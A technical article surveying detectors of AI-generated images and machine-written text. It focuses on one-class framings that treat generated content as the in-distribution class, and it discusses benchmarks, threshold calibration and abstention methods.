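# Detecting AI-Generated Images by Treating Them as the In-Distribution Class

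## What it means to make generated images the in-distribution class

A generator is a model that produces images. The best-known families are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to leave an image. A detector predicts whether a generator made a given image. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes how verified social media accounts spread a generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon, after which the stock market briefly dipped.

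Most detectors learn to separate real images from generated ones using examples of both. A detector can instead model only generated images and presume that anything that doesn't fit the model is real. The generated images it models are then the in-distribution (ID) class, and real photographs are out-of-distribution (OOD), which means only that they don't fit the model. Researchers have more often modelled real images instead. The mathematics is the same, but a detector that models generated images will mistake a poorly fitting generated image for a real one, while a detector that models real images will mistake a poorly fitting real image for a generated one.

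### The problem a detector has to solve

*MiraGe* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task as using a set of natural images, a set of generated images and perhaps some pretrained models to learn a function that classifies any new image as natural or AI-generated.

Xu and colleagues decide whether an image is "natural" by its history. Every image starts with a generation step, which may be a recording of a real scene, a computer-graphics rendering or AI synthesis, and then goes through processing such as compression, resizing and filtering. An image counts as fully AI-generated if it started with AI synthesis, whatever processing follows. A generated picture is therefore still generated after someone prints and photographs it, and heavy compression doesn't stop a photograph from counting as real. Pictures that combine several sources, such as a photograph with a swapped face,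 fall outside this definition. Because the real class is defined by exclusion, its members may have nothing in common except that no generator made them. They include holiday snapshots, scans of faded prints and frames from computer-animated cartoons.

The detector has to infer an image's origin from its pixels. In the standard test that Xu and colleagues describe, researchers train the detector on images from a few generators, often just one, and test it on images from generators that weren't in the training set.

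This is hard in practice. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1.43 million real and generated images, the latter from 42 recent generators. It based the prompt for each generated image on a description of a real one, so that detectors could not rely on subject matter, and then put test images through random chains of compression, blur, colour change, watermarking and other processing. On the hardest processed set, the best off-the-shelf conventional detector reached an AUROC of 0.550, where 0.5 is chance, and the best detector trained on the benchmark's own training images reached 0.752. Much of the drop in performance from processing came from real images that detectors began to label as generated. An ordinary real photograph may therefore count as "unusual" after passing through a few apps.

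### Dividing a space, or fencing off part of it

A closed-set classifier trains on samples of both classes and assigns every test image to one of them. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, write the usual version out. The network gives each image x a number f(x), the logit, which estimates the log odds that x is generated:

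f(x) = log [ P(x | generated) · P(generated) ] − log [ P(x | real) · P(real) ]

All the probabilities refer to the training data, and the classifier labels an image "generated" whenever f(x) is above zero. This rule compares two quantities without checking whether either is large, so an image that resembles neither training class still gets a label, sometimes with very high confidence.

Such classifiers assume that test data come from the same distribution as training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Lee, Yu and Yu (2020) point out in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* that an ordinary classifier partitions its feature space into one region per class. Those regions have no outer edge, so every point falls inside one, however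 far it is from the training data. Lee and colleagues instead put a closed sphere around each class, so that a point can lie outside all of them.

A one-class classifier draws a closed boundary around a single class and, in the strict form, is trained on no examples of anything else. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the broader task of deciding whether an item comes from the modelled distribution. It allows for several known classes, and some methods also train on sample outliers. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) did this with outliers unrelated to those in the test. For a detector whose known images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training on the sample outliers cut the false-alarm rate on known images from 34.9% to 9.5%, at a threshold that caught 95% of the test outliers. A detector can therefore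 learn from some real photographs and still treat generated images as its known class, provided that it judges each image by how well it fits the generated ones.

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) is the one-class method that matters most here, and its objective is short. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, take a network φ with weights W that turns each image into a vector of numbers, its embedding. They fix a point c in the space of embeddings, and train the network on n images of the known class to minimise

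(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first term is the mean squared distance of the embeddings from the centre. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights in each layer l, with λ setting its strength. To bring every training image close to a single point, the network has to find what the images have in common, and an image without those common features should land further away. After training, the anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre,

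s(x) = ‖φ(x; W*) − c‖²

where W* stands for the trained weights. The detector accepts x as a member of the class if s(x) is at or below a threshold τ, and rejects it otherwise. The usual practice in OOD detection, which *In or Out?* (2023) spells out, is to pick the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

A network can minimise this objective by outputting c for every input, which gives a distance of zero but makes the network useless. Ruff and colleagues prove that this collapse is an optimal solution if training can move the centre, or if any hidden layer has a bias term (a constant added to its output). They therefore remove the bias terms and fix c before training, at the mean embedding from an initial pass over some training data. Salehi and colleagues note that the method can still map everything to one point if training runs for too many epochs.

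How well the sphere works depends heavily on which images make up the known class. Ruff and colleagues took one handwritten digit at a time as the known class, with the other nine as outliers, and got AUROCs from 88.5% to 99.7%. With one kind of object from CIFAR-10 as the known class, the figures ran from 50.8% for birds, about chance, to 75.9% for ships. Photographs of birds vary much more in appearance than handwritten 1s, which share a shape.

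### Two choices of known class

In Deep SVDD, either class can go in the sphere. In the generated-ID framing, generated images are the ID class, and the detector labels any image that does not fit as real. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang et al., 2025) argues for this arrangement in detecting machine-written text. Detectors trained only on real images use the real-ID framing, in which real images are the ID class and any image that does not fit is labeled as generated.

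The difference shows when an image fits neither training collection:

| | Unusual real photograph | Image from an unseen generator |
|---|---|---|
| **Generated-ID framing** | Labelled real (correct) | Labelled real (a miss) |
| **Real-ID framing** | Labelled generated (a false accusation) | Labelled generated (correct) |

Shi and colleagues define a detector's generalisation error as the sum of two parts, which correspond to the columns of this table. The first is the extra loss on the worst-case generator compared with the training generators. The second is the extra loss on the worst-case collection of natural images compared with the training photographs. Each framing guards against only one of these losses.

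The table applies only when both images fall outside the known class, and they may not. If a new generator leaves the same traces as the old ones, its images fall inside the generated sphere and the generated-ID detector catches them. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) reports that images from unknown generators often overlap with real images in a detector's learned features. Where they do, a real-ID detector built on those features will miss them too.

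Which error is worse depends on how the detector is used. An editor checking one picture before publication can tolerate a false alarm, because a person will look again. False alarms are a bigger problem when every upload is labeled automatically. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are generated, a detector that wrongly flags 2% of real images will flag 198 real images, which is more than the total number of generated ones.

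### A worked example on one feature

Suppose a detector reduces each image to a single number x, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every group of images. The mean is 0 for images from the training generators and 4 for the training real images. Two other groups appear only at test time. Unfamiliar real images have mean −4, and images from an unseen generator have mean −3.

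A closed-set classifier puts its threshold at 2, halfway between the training means, and labels everything below it generated. A generated-ID detector accepts the interval from −2 to 2 as generated and labels the rest real. A real-ID detector accepts the interval from 2 to 6 as real and labels the rest generated. The normal distribution then gives the share of each group that each detector labels generated:

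| Group (mean of x) | Closed-set threshold at 2 | Generated-ID interval [−2, 2] | Real-ID interval [2, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training generators (0) | 97.7% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Training real images (4) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Unfamiliar real images (−4) | nearly 100% | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| Unseen generator (−3) | nearly 100% | 15.9% | nearly 100% |

All three perform similarly on the training groups. On the unfamiliar real images, the closed-set threshold is wrong almost every time, with very high confidence. With equal numbers of real and generated training images, the logit is f(x) = 8 − 4x, so a typical unfamiliar photograph at x = −4 gets a logit of 24, or odds of about 26 billion to one that it is generated. That photograph lies four standard deviations from the average generated image and eight from the average real one. The formula only compares these distances, so it strongly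 favors the generated class even though the photograph is far from both.

The generated-ID interval labels only about 2.3% of the unfamiliar photographs as generated, but it also catches only about 16% of the unseen generator's images. Widening the interval to run from −4 to 4 would catch 84% of those images, but it would also label half of the unfamiliar photographs and half of the familiar ones as generated.

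The closed-set classifier's success with the unseen generator is partly luck, because that generator falls on the generated side of the threshold. If its mean were at +3 instead, all three detectors would catch only about 16% of its images. Yang and colleagues find that actual detectors tend to err in this direction, placing images from unfamiliar generators towards the real side of the boundary and classifying them as real.

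### Scoring a detector

Papers in this area often report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive item a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gets 100% and an uninformative one gets 50%. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of the positives, so lower is better.

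Both definitions depend on which class is treated as positive, and this varies between papers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD items as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID items that the detector wrongly flags as OOD. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treat ID items as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD items that the detector wrongly accepts as ID. In work on generated images, such as that of Gushchin and colleagues, false positives are real images labelled generated, whichever class the detector models.

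The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC as long as the score changes sign along with the labels, but it can change FPR95. Suppose the generated-ID detector from the example uses the distance of x from 0 as its anomaly score and is tested on unfamiliar real images against an even mix of images from the training generators and the unseen one. Its AUROC is about 88% under either convention, but its FPR95 is about 61% if generated images are the positives and about 38% if real images are. FPR95 figures from two papers therefore shouldn't be compared without checking which class each paper treats as positive.

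AUROC is also an incomplete measure, because it evaluates ranking and not where the threshold sits. An AUROC below 50% means that the ranking runs backwards. In the example, when the test set contains only the unseen generator's images and the unfamiliar photographs, the generated-ID score has an AUROC of 76%, while the closed-set logit and the real-ID distance both have 24%. Those two detectors flag practically every image from the unseen generator, but they rank the real photographs as even more suspicious. Gushchin and colleagues list an even lower AUROC, 8.12%, for AIDE, an off-the-shelf detector, on the older benchmark GenImage. A number so far below chance suggests a reversed cue or reversed labels more than an absence of signal.

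### Two assumptions

The case for the generated-ID framing rests on two claims about the world.

1. Generated images form a compact class that a training set can sample well, so that a boundary around the available examples also encloses most of what other generators produce.
2. Real images do not form such a class, so that no collection of photographs, however large, can stand for all the others.

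The claims are independent, and the framing needs both. If generated images are too scattered, the detector misses images from new generators, as the interval in the example does. If real images are easy to sample, hardly any photograph is unfamiliar, and the framing loses its main advantage over the two rival approaches. If neither class is compact, no choice of known class gives a reliable boundary.

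Yang and colleagues assume nearly the opposite in their derivation, that the distribution of real images stays stable between training and use and the shift happens mainly in generated images. That assumption favors modeling real images. But they also assume that a new generator shifts the generated class systematically, reasoning that images from different GANs and diffusion models deviate coherently in texture and frequency. Xu and colleagues are cautiously hopeful on the same point. Generators often share network components, so shared traces probably exist, although a future architecture could remove the ones that detectors rely on today.

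Whether a class is compact also depends on the features used to represent it. Generators imitate photographs, so generated images will be about as varied in subject as photographs. Any compactness has to appear in features that ignore the subject and keep traces of the generation process. Gushchin and colleagues supply some evidence that such features exist. They described each image by its content, composition and quality, then kept only the images, roughly 12% of the pool, whose descriptions fell in regions where real and generated images were about equally common. On these images, the mean AUROC of the pretrained detectors fell only from 0.826 to 0.809. It should have fallen much further if the detectors had relied mainly on content, composition and quality.

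## What two-class detectors do with unfamiliar images

The closed-set classifier in the worked example labelled almost every unfamiliar photograph as generated. Neural networks trained in the usual way tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that a network trained on photographs and images from one GAN labels almost all unfamiliar images as real, including those from newer generators.

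### The real class as a default

Ojha and colleagues studied a detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had released in 2020, which later papers call CNNSpot. Its training set has 360,000 photographs in 20 categories and 360,000 images that ProGAN, an early GAN, produced in the same categories. CNNSpot does fairly well on other GANs. Ojha and colleagues tried it on other families too, with equal numbers of real and generated images for each generator:

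| Test generator | Family | Real images labelled real | Generated images labelled generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | GAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | Diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E mini | Autoregressive | 99.6% | 4.9% |

In the last three rows, the network got nearly all the real images right and nearly all the generated ones wrong. Its overall accuracy of 51–52% is close to that of guessing, but guessing would get about half of each class right.

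To see why, Ojha and colleagues plotted the features from the network's second-to-last layer in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualizing high-dimensional data. ProGAN's images formed one tight cluster. ProGAN's training photographs, the diffusion images and the web photographs used to train the diffusion model formed a second, looser one. Ojha and colleagues call the real class a "sink class" because it holds anything that isn't ProGAN's kind of fake. The tightness of the ProGAN cluster is weak evidence, since t-SNE doesn't preserve density and a cluster's size on the plot is a poor guide to its true spread. The mixing of the other three groups is easier to believe because it is consistent with the accuracy figures.

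They attribute this to the network learning a shortcut. They removed the coarse content from each image, averaged the remaining fine detail over 2,000 images per generator, and computed which spatial frequencies it contained. CycleGAN and StarGAN images both showed a distinct repeating pattern, but neither the diffusion models' images nor photographs did. A network can separate ProGAN's images from photographs by checking for such traces, without learning anything about photographs.

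A cruder detector, which Ojha and colleagues trained on the frequency spectra of photographs and CycleGAN images, shows the same behaviour more clearly. It caught every image from CycleGAN and StarGAN, whose spectra share a grid pattern, but at most 4% of the images from any other generator. It correctly labelled 99.6% of real images.

Such a network already behaves like a generated-ID detector, although it wasn't designed as one. It labels an image generated if it detects traces of the training generator, and real otherwise. However, Deep SVDD's boundary encloses the generated class on all sides, whereas CNNSpot has only a cut-off, so CNNSpot still labels an image generated when its traces are stronger than those in any training image.

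This makes the generated-ID framing harder to justify. Its main claimed advantage is that it avoids flagging unfamiliar photographs as generated, but ordinary two-class training already seems to avoid much of this, at least for photographs that haven't been heavily processed. A generated-ID detector therefore has to offer something more, such as better detection of unseen generators. Some later detectors accept the asymmetry and count only generation traces as evidence, while SimLBR reverses it and makes "generated" the default.

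Training on images from more generators didn't solve the problem in Ojha and colleagues' tests. A network trained on images from both ProGAN and a latent diffusion model did well on those two families but still did poorly on others, such as DALL-E mini.

### Features that nobody trained for the task

Ojha and colleagues' remedy was to stop the network from learning its own features. They used CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images with their captions, and kept its weights frozen. CLIP turns each image x into a vector φ(x) of 768 numbers. The simplest classifier compares that vector with those of the known generated images fᵢ and the known real images rᵢ, and labels x generated if

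minᵢ d(φ(x), φ(fᵢ)) < minᵢ d(φ(x), φ(rᵢ))

where d is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors. In other words, the image gets the label of its nearest neighbour. Their alternative is a linear classifier, which learns one weight for each of the 768 numbers.

With ProGAN as the only training generator, both versions averaged 82–84% accuracy on diffusion and autoregressive models, compared with 53–58% for CNNSpot's variants. The gain depended on keeping CLIP's weights frozen. When Ojha and colleagues trained all of the weights on the same data, the detector caught only 23% of generated images across the 19 test sets, fewer than CNNSpot did. The gain also depended on the choice of encoder, since frozen encoders trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did much worse than CLIP.

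The frozen features reduced the bias towards classifying images as real but did not remove it. The most accurate nearest-neighbour version, which uses a vote among nine neighbours, correctly classified 92.6% of real images and 76.0% of generated ones. For images generated by guided diffusion, the figure was 48.8%.

### Moving the threshold

A detector can miss a generated image because its score contains no useful information about the image, or because the score is informative but the threshold is in the wrong place. Ojha and colleagues tested the second possibility by choosing the best CNNSpot threshold for each test set using that set's own labels, which would be unavailable in practice. Average accuracy rose from 64.7% to 76.3%, still well below the 84.3% of the nearest-neighbour classifier. They concluded that the threshold was only part of the problem.

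In February 2026, Yang and colleagues were more hopeful, partly because they also looked at newer detectors. They plotted CNNSpot's logits for images from several generators missing from its training set, including StyleGAN2 and Midjourney. These logits had shifted towards the real side more or less as a group, so zero was no longer a sensible threshold.

Their correction starts from the fact that the logit f(x) reflects the training data, whereas the best rule for the test data uses the test data's own log odds. If real images have the same distribution in both, the test log odds equal f(x) + Δ(x), where

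Δ(x) = log [ P_test(x | generated) / P_train(x | generated) ] + log [ odds_test / odds_train ]

and "odds" means the ratio of generated to real images in each collection. The second term is the same for every image. Yang and colleagues assume that the first term is also roughly constant across the new generator's images. Then Δ is a single number, and the detector should label x generated whenever f(x) exceeds α = −Δ. Nothing inside the network has to change.

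Taken literally, that assumption is much too strong. Probabilities have to sum to one, so if the ratio were constant over everything the new generator makes, the new generator's distribution would be the old one's restricted to a subset of images and rescaled. But the method works as long as the best rule for the new data is still a single cut-off on the score.

The one-feature example shows both the benefit and the limit of moving the threshold. If the unseen generator's mean is +3, with familiar photographs still at 4 and equal numbers of each, the first term of Δ is 3x − 4.5, which is far from constant. But f(x) = 8 − 4x, so f(x) + Δ(x) = 3.5 − x, and the best rule is to label everything below 3.5 as generated. Moving the threshold from 2 to 3.5 raises the share of generated images caught from 16% to 69%, but also raises the share of photographs wrongly flagged from 2% to 31%. Average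 accuracy rises from 57% to 69%, and no threshold can do better because the two groups overlap.

To find α in practice, Yang and colleagues take about 100 images from the test set. If they have labels, they smooth each class's logits into a density curve and pick the α that minimises

P(f(x) > α | real) + P(f(x) ≤ α | generated)

Without labels, they aim for the low point between the two peaks that the classes should form in the distribution of logits. Their formula for that point reduces to the average of the smoothed logits.

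They applied both versions to nine existing detectors. The table gives average accuracy for four of them on a benchmark with 16 generators and on GenImage, which has eight. UnivFD is Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier, RINE uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers, and Effort tries to separate traces of forgery from subject matter.

| Detector | 16 generators: original | With labels | Without labels | GenImage: original | With labels | Without labels |
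|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 70.8% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 69.4% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| UnivFD | 78.4% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| RINE | 86.8% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 81.8% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Effort | 79.4% | 89.5% | 85.1% | 91.4% | 96.6% | 96.3% |

Changing the threshold raised RINE's accuracy on GLIDE, a diffusion model, from 53.2% to 97.3%, so its scores had already separated the two classes almost perfectly and only the threshold was wrong. CNNSpot's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose only from 50.6% to 64.6%. This fits Ojha and colleagues' view that the older network has little other information to use when an image lacks the traces it learned to recognize.

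The correction does not always help. Without labels, it cut CNNSpot's accuracy on BigGAN images in GenImage from 50.0% to 38.1%. On Chameleon, a benchmark of generated images that human annotators consistently took for real, the nine detectors' accuracies ranged from 57% to 63% before correction and from 59% to 67% after it, even when the correction used labels. Their scores for Chameleon's real and generated images overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

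The data requirement may be a bigger obstacle than these failures. The 100 images come from the test set itself, so someone must already have a sample of the new generator's output, and the generator is no longer strictly unseen. The version without labels also depends on the proportion of generated images. In most of these test sets it is half, which puts the average logit between the two humps. If only one upload in 100 were generated, the average would be almost in the middle of the hump for real images, and the detector would flag roughly half of all real images.

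### Detectors on the generators of 2026

In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (July 2026) tested 16 published detectors on images from seven recent generators. They collected photographs from the web, had a model describe each one, and fed the descriptions to the generators. They kept only images that scored well on an automatic measure of visual quality, so the fakes are not obviously flawed. Detectors that had reached 91–96% on GenImage dropped to 52–79%.

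Thirteen of the 16 recognised real images better than generated ones, on average over the seven generators. This table shows a selection, with the lowest and highest figures across the generators:

| Detector | Real images labelled real | Generated images labelled generated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 98.5–99.6% | 0–2.7% | 49.8% |
| ForgeLens | 99.0–100% | 0–98.9% | 59.4% |
| PROBE | 86.9–89.8% | 19.2–96.7% | 70.6% |
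| DINO-Det | 93.8–94.7% | 29.4–86.8% | 76.5% |
| NPR | 60.4–63.7% | 59.2–91.2% | 67.5% |
| Effort | 38.3–40.5% | 69.2–97.1% | 60.2% |
| LOTA | 8.3–8.8% | 88.5–95.6% | 49.8% |

UnivFD was designed in 2023 to keep the real class from becoming a sink for unfamiliar images, but its own real class is now a nearly perfect sink. It labeled every image from Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2, the two commercial generators in the test, as real. ForgeLens's detection rate depended heavily on the generator. At the same threshold, and with almost no false alarms, it caught 98.9% of GPT-Image 2's images and none of Nano Banana 2's.

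LOTA, Effort and, on most generators, NPR tend to label unfamiliar images as generated. LOTA does this to more than 90% of real photographs, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell generated images from real ones. One possible reason is that these photographs have been through processing that the detector's training photographs had not, which would match what Gushchin and colleagues saw with processed images. Defaulting to "real" for unfamiliar images is therefore common but far from universal. A detector that defaults to "generated" would do badly if generated images were the in-distribution class, because it would accept unfamiliar photographs as members of that class.

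Detectors did much better when trained on newer images. Jiang and colleagues retrained 13 of them on photographs and images from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image. On the seven generators, UnivFD rose from 49.8% to 79.0%, and another detector, LTD, rose from 56.0% to 92.8%. Six of those generators were absent from the new training set, so recent generators must share some detectable traces. The improvement didn't carry over well to images collected online, where the retrained LTD averaged 59.7%.

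Jiang and colleagues also tried to counter the bias toward "real" during training. Each training batch for their detector, FPD, contains more generated than real images, so mistakes on generated images count more. FPD had the best average accuracy on the seven generators, 79.8%, but it was still more accurate on real images (about 90%) than on generated ones (33% to 89%).

### Leaving unfamiliar images undecided

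All of these detectors must give every image one of two labels. Out-of-distribution detection also allows a third answer. It can treat both known real images and known generated images as in-distribution, and refer anything that fits neither to a person. If the person called every referred image real, the result would be the one-class framing with generated images as ID, and calling every one generated would give the real-ID framing.

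Maier and Riess (2024), in *Reliable Out-of-Distribution Recognition of Synthetic Images*, built such a system around a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over values, so each run draws a new set of weights and can give a different answer for the same image. Maier and Riess run the network T = 20 times. If pₜ(x) is the output on run t, the prediction is the mean and the uncertainty comes from the variance:

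p̄(x) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(x)

Var(x) = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ (pₜ(x) − p̄(x))²

All the likely sets of weights fit the training data reasonably well. If their predictions for a new image differ, the training data didn't determine how to label it. To encourage such differences on unfamiliar images, Maier and Riess add random noise to copies of the training images and train the network to be uncertain about the noisy copies.

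The network has separate outputs for "real", "synthetic" and "compressed". They don't have to sum to one, so an image can score high on two or low on all three. JPEG compression is a common reason detectors mistake generated images for real ones, so the network includes the "compressed" output to help the system spot that error.

It abstains under any of these conditions:

- No output reaches 0.5.
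- The uncertainty is more than twice its average on familiar test images.
- Heatmaps of the image regions behind the "real" and "compressed" outputs are nearly identical, which suggests that compression artefacts produced the verdict.

In one experiment with ProGAN as the only training generator, the detector averaged 70.4% accuracy over ProGAN and eight unseen generators when it had to classify every image. Average accuracy rose only to 73.8% when the uncertainty rule removed the doubtful images. The detector stayed close to chance on two of the generators, going from 50.0% to 52.2% on StyleGAN3 and from 50.6% to 51.0% on DALL-E 2. The sink class is a likely explanation, because an image without the familiar traces may be grouped with ordinary photographs, and all 20 runs then classify it as real.

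Abstention helped more with a version trained on Stable Diffusion images and photographs from COCO, another standard collection. The undecided rates below come from a separate comparison, so they may be higher when all three rules are applied.

| Test images | Wrong with the 0.5 rule alone | Wrong with all three rules | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs (familiar) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 5% |
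| Stable Diffusion (familiar) | 0.4% | 0% | 3% |
| DALL-E 2 | 2.7% | 0% | 29% |
| NCSN++ | 2.0% | 0.2% | 49% |
| DDPM | 0.2% | 0% | 57% |
| GLIDE | 8.0% | 1.6% | 84% |

The low error rates can mislead because Maier and Riess seem to divide errors by all images, including undecided ones. Nearly all the rates are whole multiples of 1/500, and the test samples had 500 images. By this measure, a detector that never answered would have an error rate of zero. For GLIDE, at most 16% of images got an answer, so if 1.6% of all images were misclassified, at least one in ten answers was wrong.

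The heatmap rule was most useful on images from social media. Maier and Riess tested the network on 100 StyleGAN faces from Twitter. With the 0.5 rule alone, it got 90 of them wrong. Adding the uncertainty rule still left 74 errors, because the network had labelled those faces real with low uncertainty. The heatmap rule, which checks for one specific, known cause of error, cut the errors to 16, and all the rules together cut them to 14.

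Maiano, Casadei and Amerini (2025), in *Enhancing Abnormality identification*, use a second network to detect unfamiliar images. Their main network labels an image real or fake and also reconstructs it from the network's internal features. The training loss weights classification at 0.9 and reconstruction at 0.1. The second network, which they call the abnormality module, receives the class probabilities, the internal features and the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. From these it estimates the risk that the image comes from outside the training distribution. They expect reconstruction to get worse on unfamiliar images.

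The module needs unfamiliar images for training. Maiano and colleagues made artificial ones by blurring, compressing, rotating or adding noise to training images, and in some cases also supplied actual out-of-distribution images. They divided a deepfake dataset into familiar and unfamiliar parts in several ways and measured how well the module distinguished them. The baseline treats a low class probability as a sign of unfamiliarity, without using a second network.

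| Familiar / unfamiliar | Baseline AUROC | Module, artificial outliers | Module, artificial and actual outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces / other subjects | 77.9% | 91.6% | nearly 100% |
| GANs / other sources | 62.1% | 63.4% | 92.7% |
| Random split of generation methods | 69.7% | 60.1% | 80.0% |

The split by subject gives impressive numbers, but telling faces from other subjects is weak evidence that a detector can recognise a new generator. The other two rows are closer to the real problem, and in those the module did about as well as the baseline or worse without actual outliers. Actual outliers helped a lot, but they are images from outside the familiar set, and no such images are available in advance from a truly new generator.

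Maiano and colleagues also report FPR95, a fairly direct measure of how many familiar images the detector would also abstain on. The positives are presumably the unfamiliar images, since the module outputs a risk of being unfamiliar. On the GAN split with artificial outliers, the FPR95 was 90%, so catching 95% of unfamiliar images would mean referring 90% of familiar ones too, leaving the detector to classify only 10% of them. With actual outliers added, it would still mean referring 59% of familiar images.

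Maier and Riess's figures allow a rough estimate for a platform. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploads come from GLIDE and the rest are photographs like those in COCO. The system would refer about 84 of the generated images and about 495 of the photographs, so reviewers would check 579 images, about one in seven of them generated. That number is manageable, but at the table's error rate of 0.2% the system would also misclassify about 20 photographs without referring them. The estimate assumes that the photographs resemble the training set, and Maier and Riess found that uncertainty rose sharply once images had been uploaded to almost any of the platforms. Reviewers would also need more than visual inspection, because people consistently mistook Chameleon's generated images for real ones.

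## Machine-written text as the in-distribution class

In October 2025, Zeng and colleagues built a text detector that, unlike any of those above, draws a closed boundary around generated material and presumes that everything outside it is human. Their paper, *Human Texts Are Outliers*, argues for the generated-ID framing with a claim about human writing, some measurements, a theorem and a set of experiments. Very little of the reasoning depends on the data being words, so if it holds up, it could apply to photographs too.

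Zeng and colleagues argue that human writing isn't a single distribution, because it varies by author, genre and website, and no training set samples all of that variation. They expect machine text to be compact because it comes from a limited family of language models with shared statistical patterns. They argue that a two-class detector memorises the human texts in its training set instead of learning what makes a text unlike machine writing in general, so it fails on other kinds of human writing.

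### How spread out the two classes are

To support the claim, Zeng and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to encode texts as vectors, then measured average cosine distances between them. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). The texts came from two benchmarks. DeepFake, which contains only text despite its name, has human writing from ten domains and the output of 27 language models. RAID includes texts that its makers altered to fool detectors, for example by paraphrasing them or misspelling words.

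| | Machine to machine | Human to human | Human to machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFake | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| RAID, altered texts | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Human texts are further apart than machine texts in both rows. In the RAID row, they are also further from each other, on average, than from machine texts, as one would expect of outliers scattered around a tight cluster.

The distances in the DeepFake row may partly reflect the encoder's training, which would make them less informative than they look. They imply that the cosine of the angle between the average human vector and the average machine vector is about −0.998, so the two averages point in almost exactly opposite directions. Human and machine texts on the same subjects wouldn't normally be separated this much unless someone had trained the encoder to push them apart. Zeng and colleagues describe the encoder as pretrained with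 a contrastive loss, which pulls some items together and pushes others apart, and the near-opposite directions suggest that this training used the human and machine labels. The RAID row is also ambiguous, because human texts would look scattered if the encoder had wrongly placed some of them among the machine texts.

Better evidence comes from a model that was not trained for detection. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) fed human and machine texts to Llama-8B, a general-purpose language model, and compared its internal vectors. The vectors for machine text varied mostly along fewer directions and had a lower intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe the shape they form. The pattern appeared first in Wikipedia articles and then in other domains. So machine text does seem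 to be the more compact class.

But it's less clear that this compactness calls for a one-class detector. Quaremba and colleagues found that each domain and each generator occupies its own small region, so the machine class is more like a group of clusters than one ball. When they trained ordinary two-class linear classifiers on the same vectors, 10 to 100 example texts were enough for nearly the best performance. The classifiers outperformed existing detectors by up to 11 points of AUROC in unfamiliar settings. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that two-class training fails because nobody can sample human writing. A linear classifier only needs a direction along which human and machine texts differ, not a faithful picture of everything humans write, and the directions found on different datasets were closely aligned.

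Spread is also measured over a collection of texts, but a detector has to judge one text at a time. Quaremba and colleagues tested an older detector that relies on the intrinsic dimension of each text in 16 settings. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, and most were close to chance.

### Three ways to score a text

Zeng and colleagues trained three versions of their detector. The simplest is Deep SVDD with machine texts inside the sphere.

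The version based on HRN, a one-class method from 2020, gives each text a single number g(x) and converts it to a probability of being machine-written with the sigmoid function σ. It minimises

E[ −log σ(g(x)) ] + λ ‖∇ₓ g(x)‖ⁿ

over machine texts only. The first term rewards high probabilities for those texts. The second penalises a score that changes steeply as the input changes, with λ = 0.1 and n = 12. Because the exponent is so large, a slope of 0.5 costs about 0.00002 and a slope of 2 costs about 410, so the penalty works almost like a speed limit. Like Deep SVDD's objective, this one has a useless solution. A network that gave every input the same very high score would make both terms almost zero. Zeng and colleagues train one HRN classifier per family of language models and average the scores.

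The energy version starts with a classifier that tells the machine generators apart. It produces one logit fᵢ(x) per generator, and the energy of a text is

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

The energy is very low if at least one logit is very high, meaning that the text strongly resembles the output of some known generator. To widen the gap between the classes, the training loss adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

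λ { E_machine[ max(0, E(x) − m_in)² ] + E_human[ max(0, m_out − E(x))² ] }

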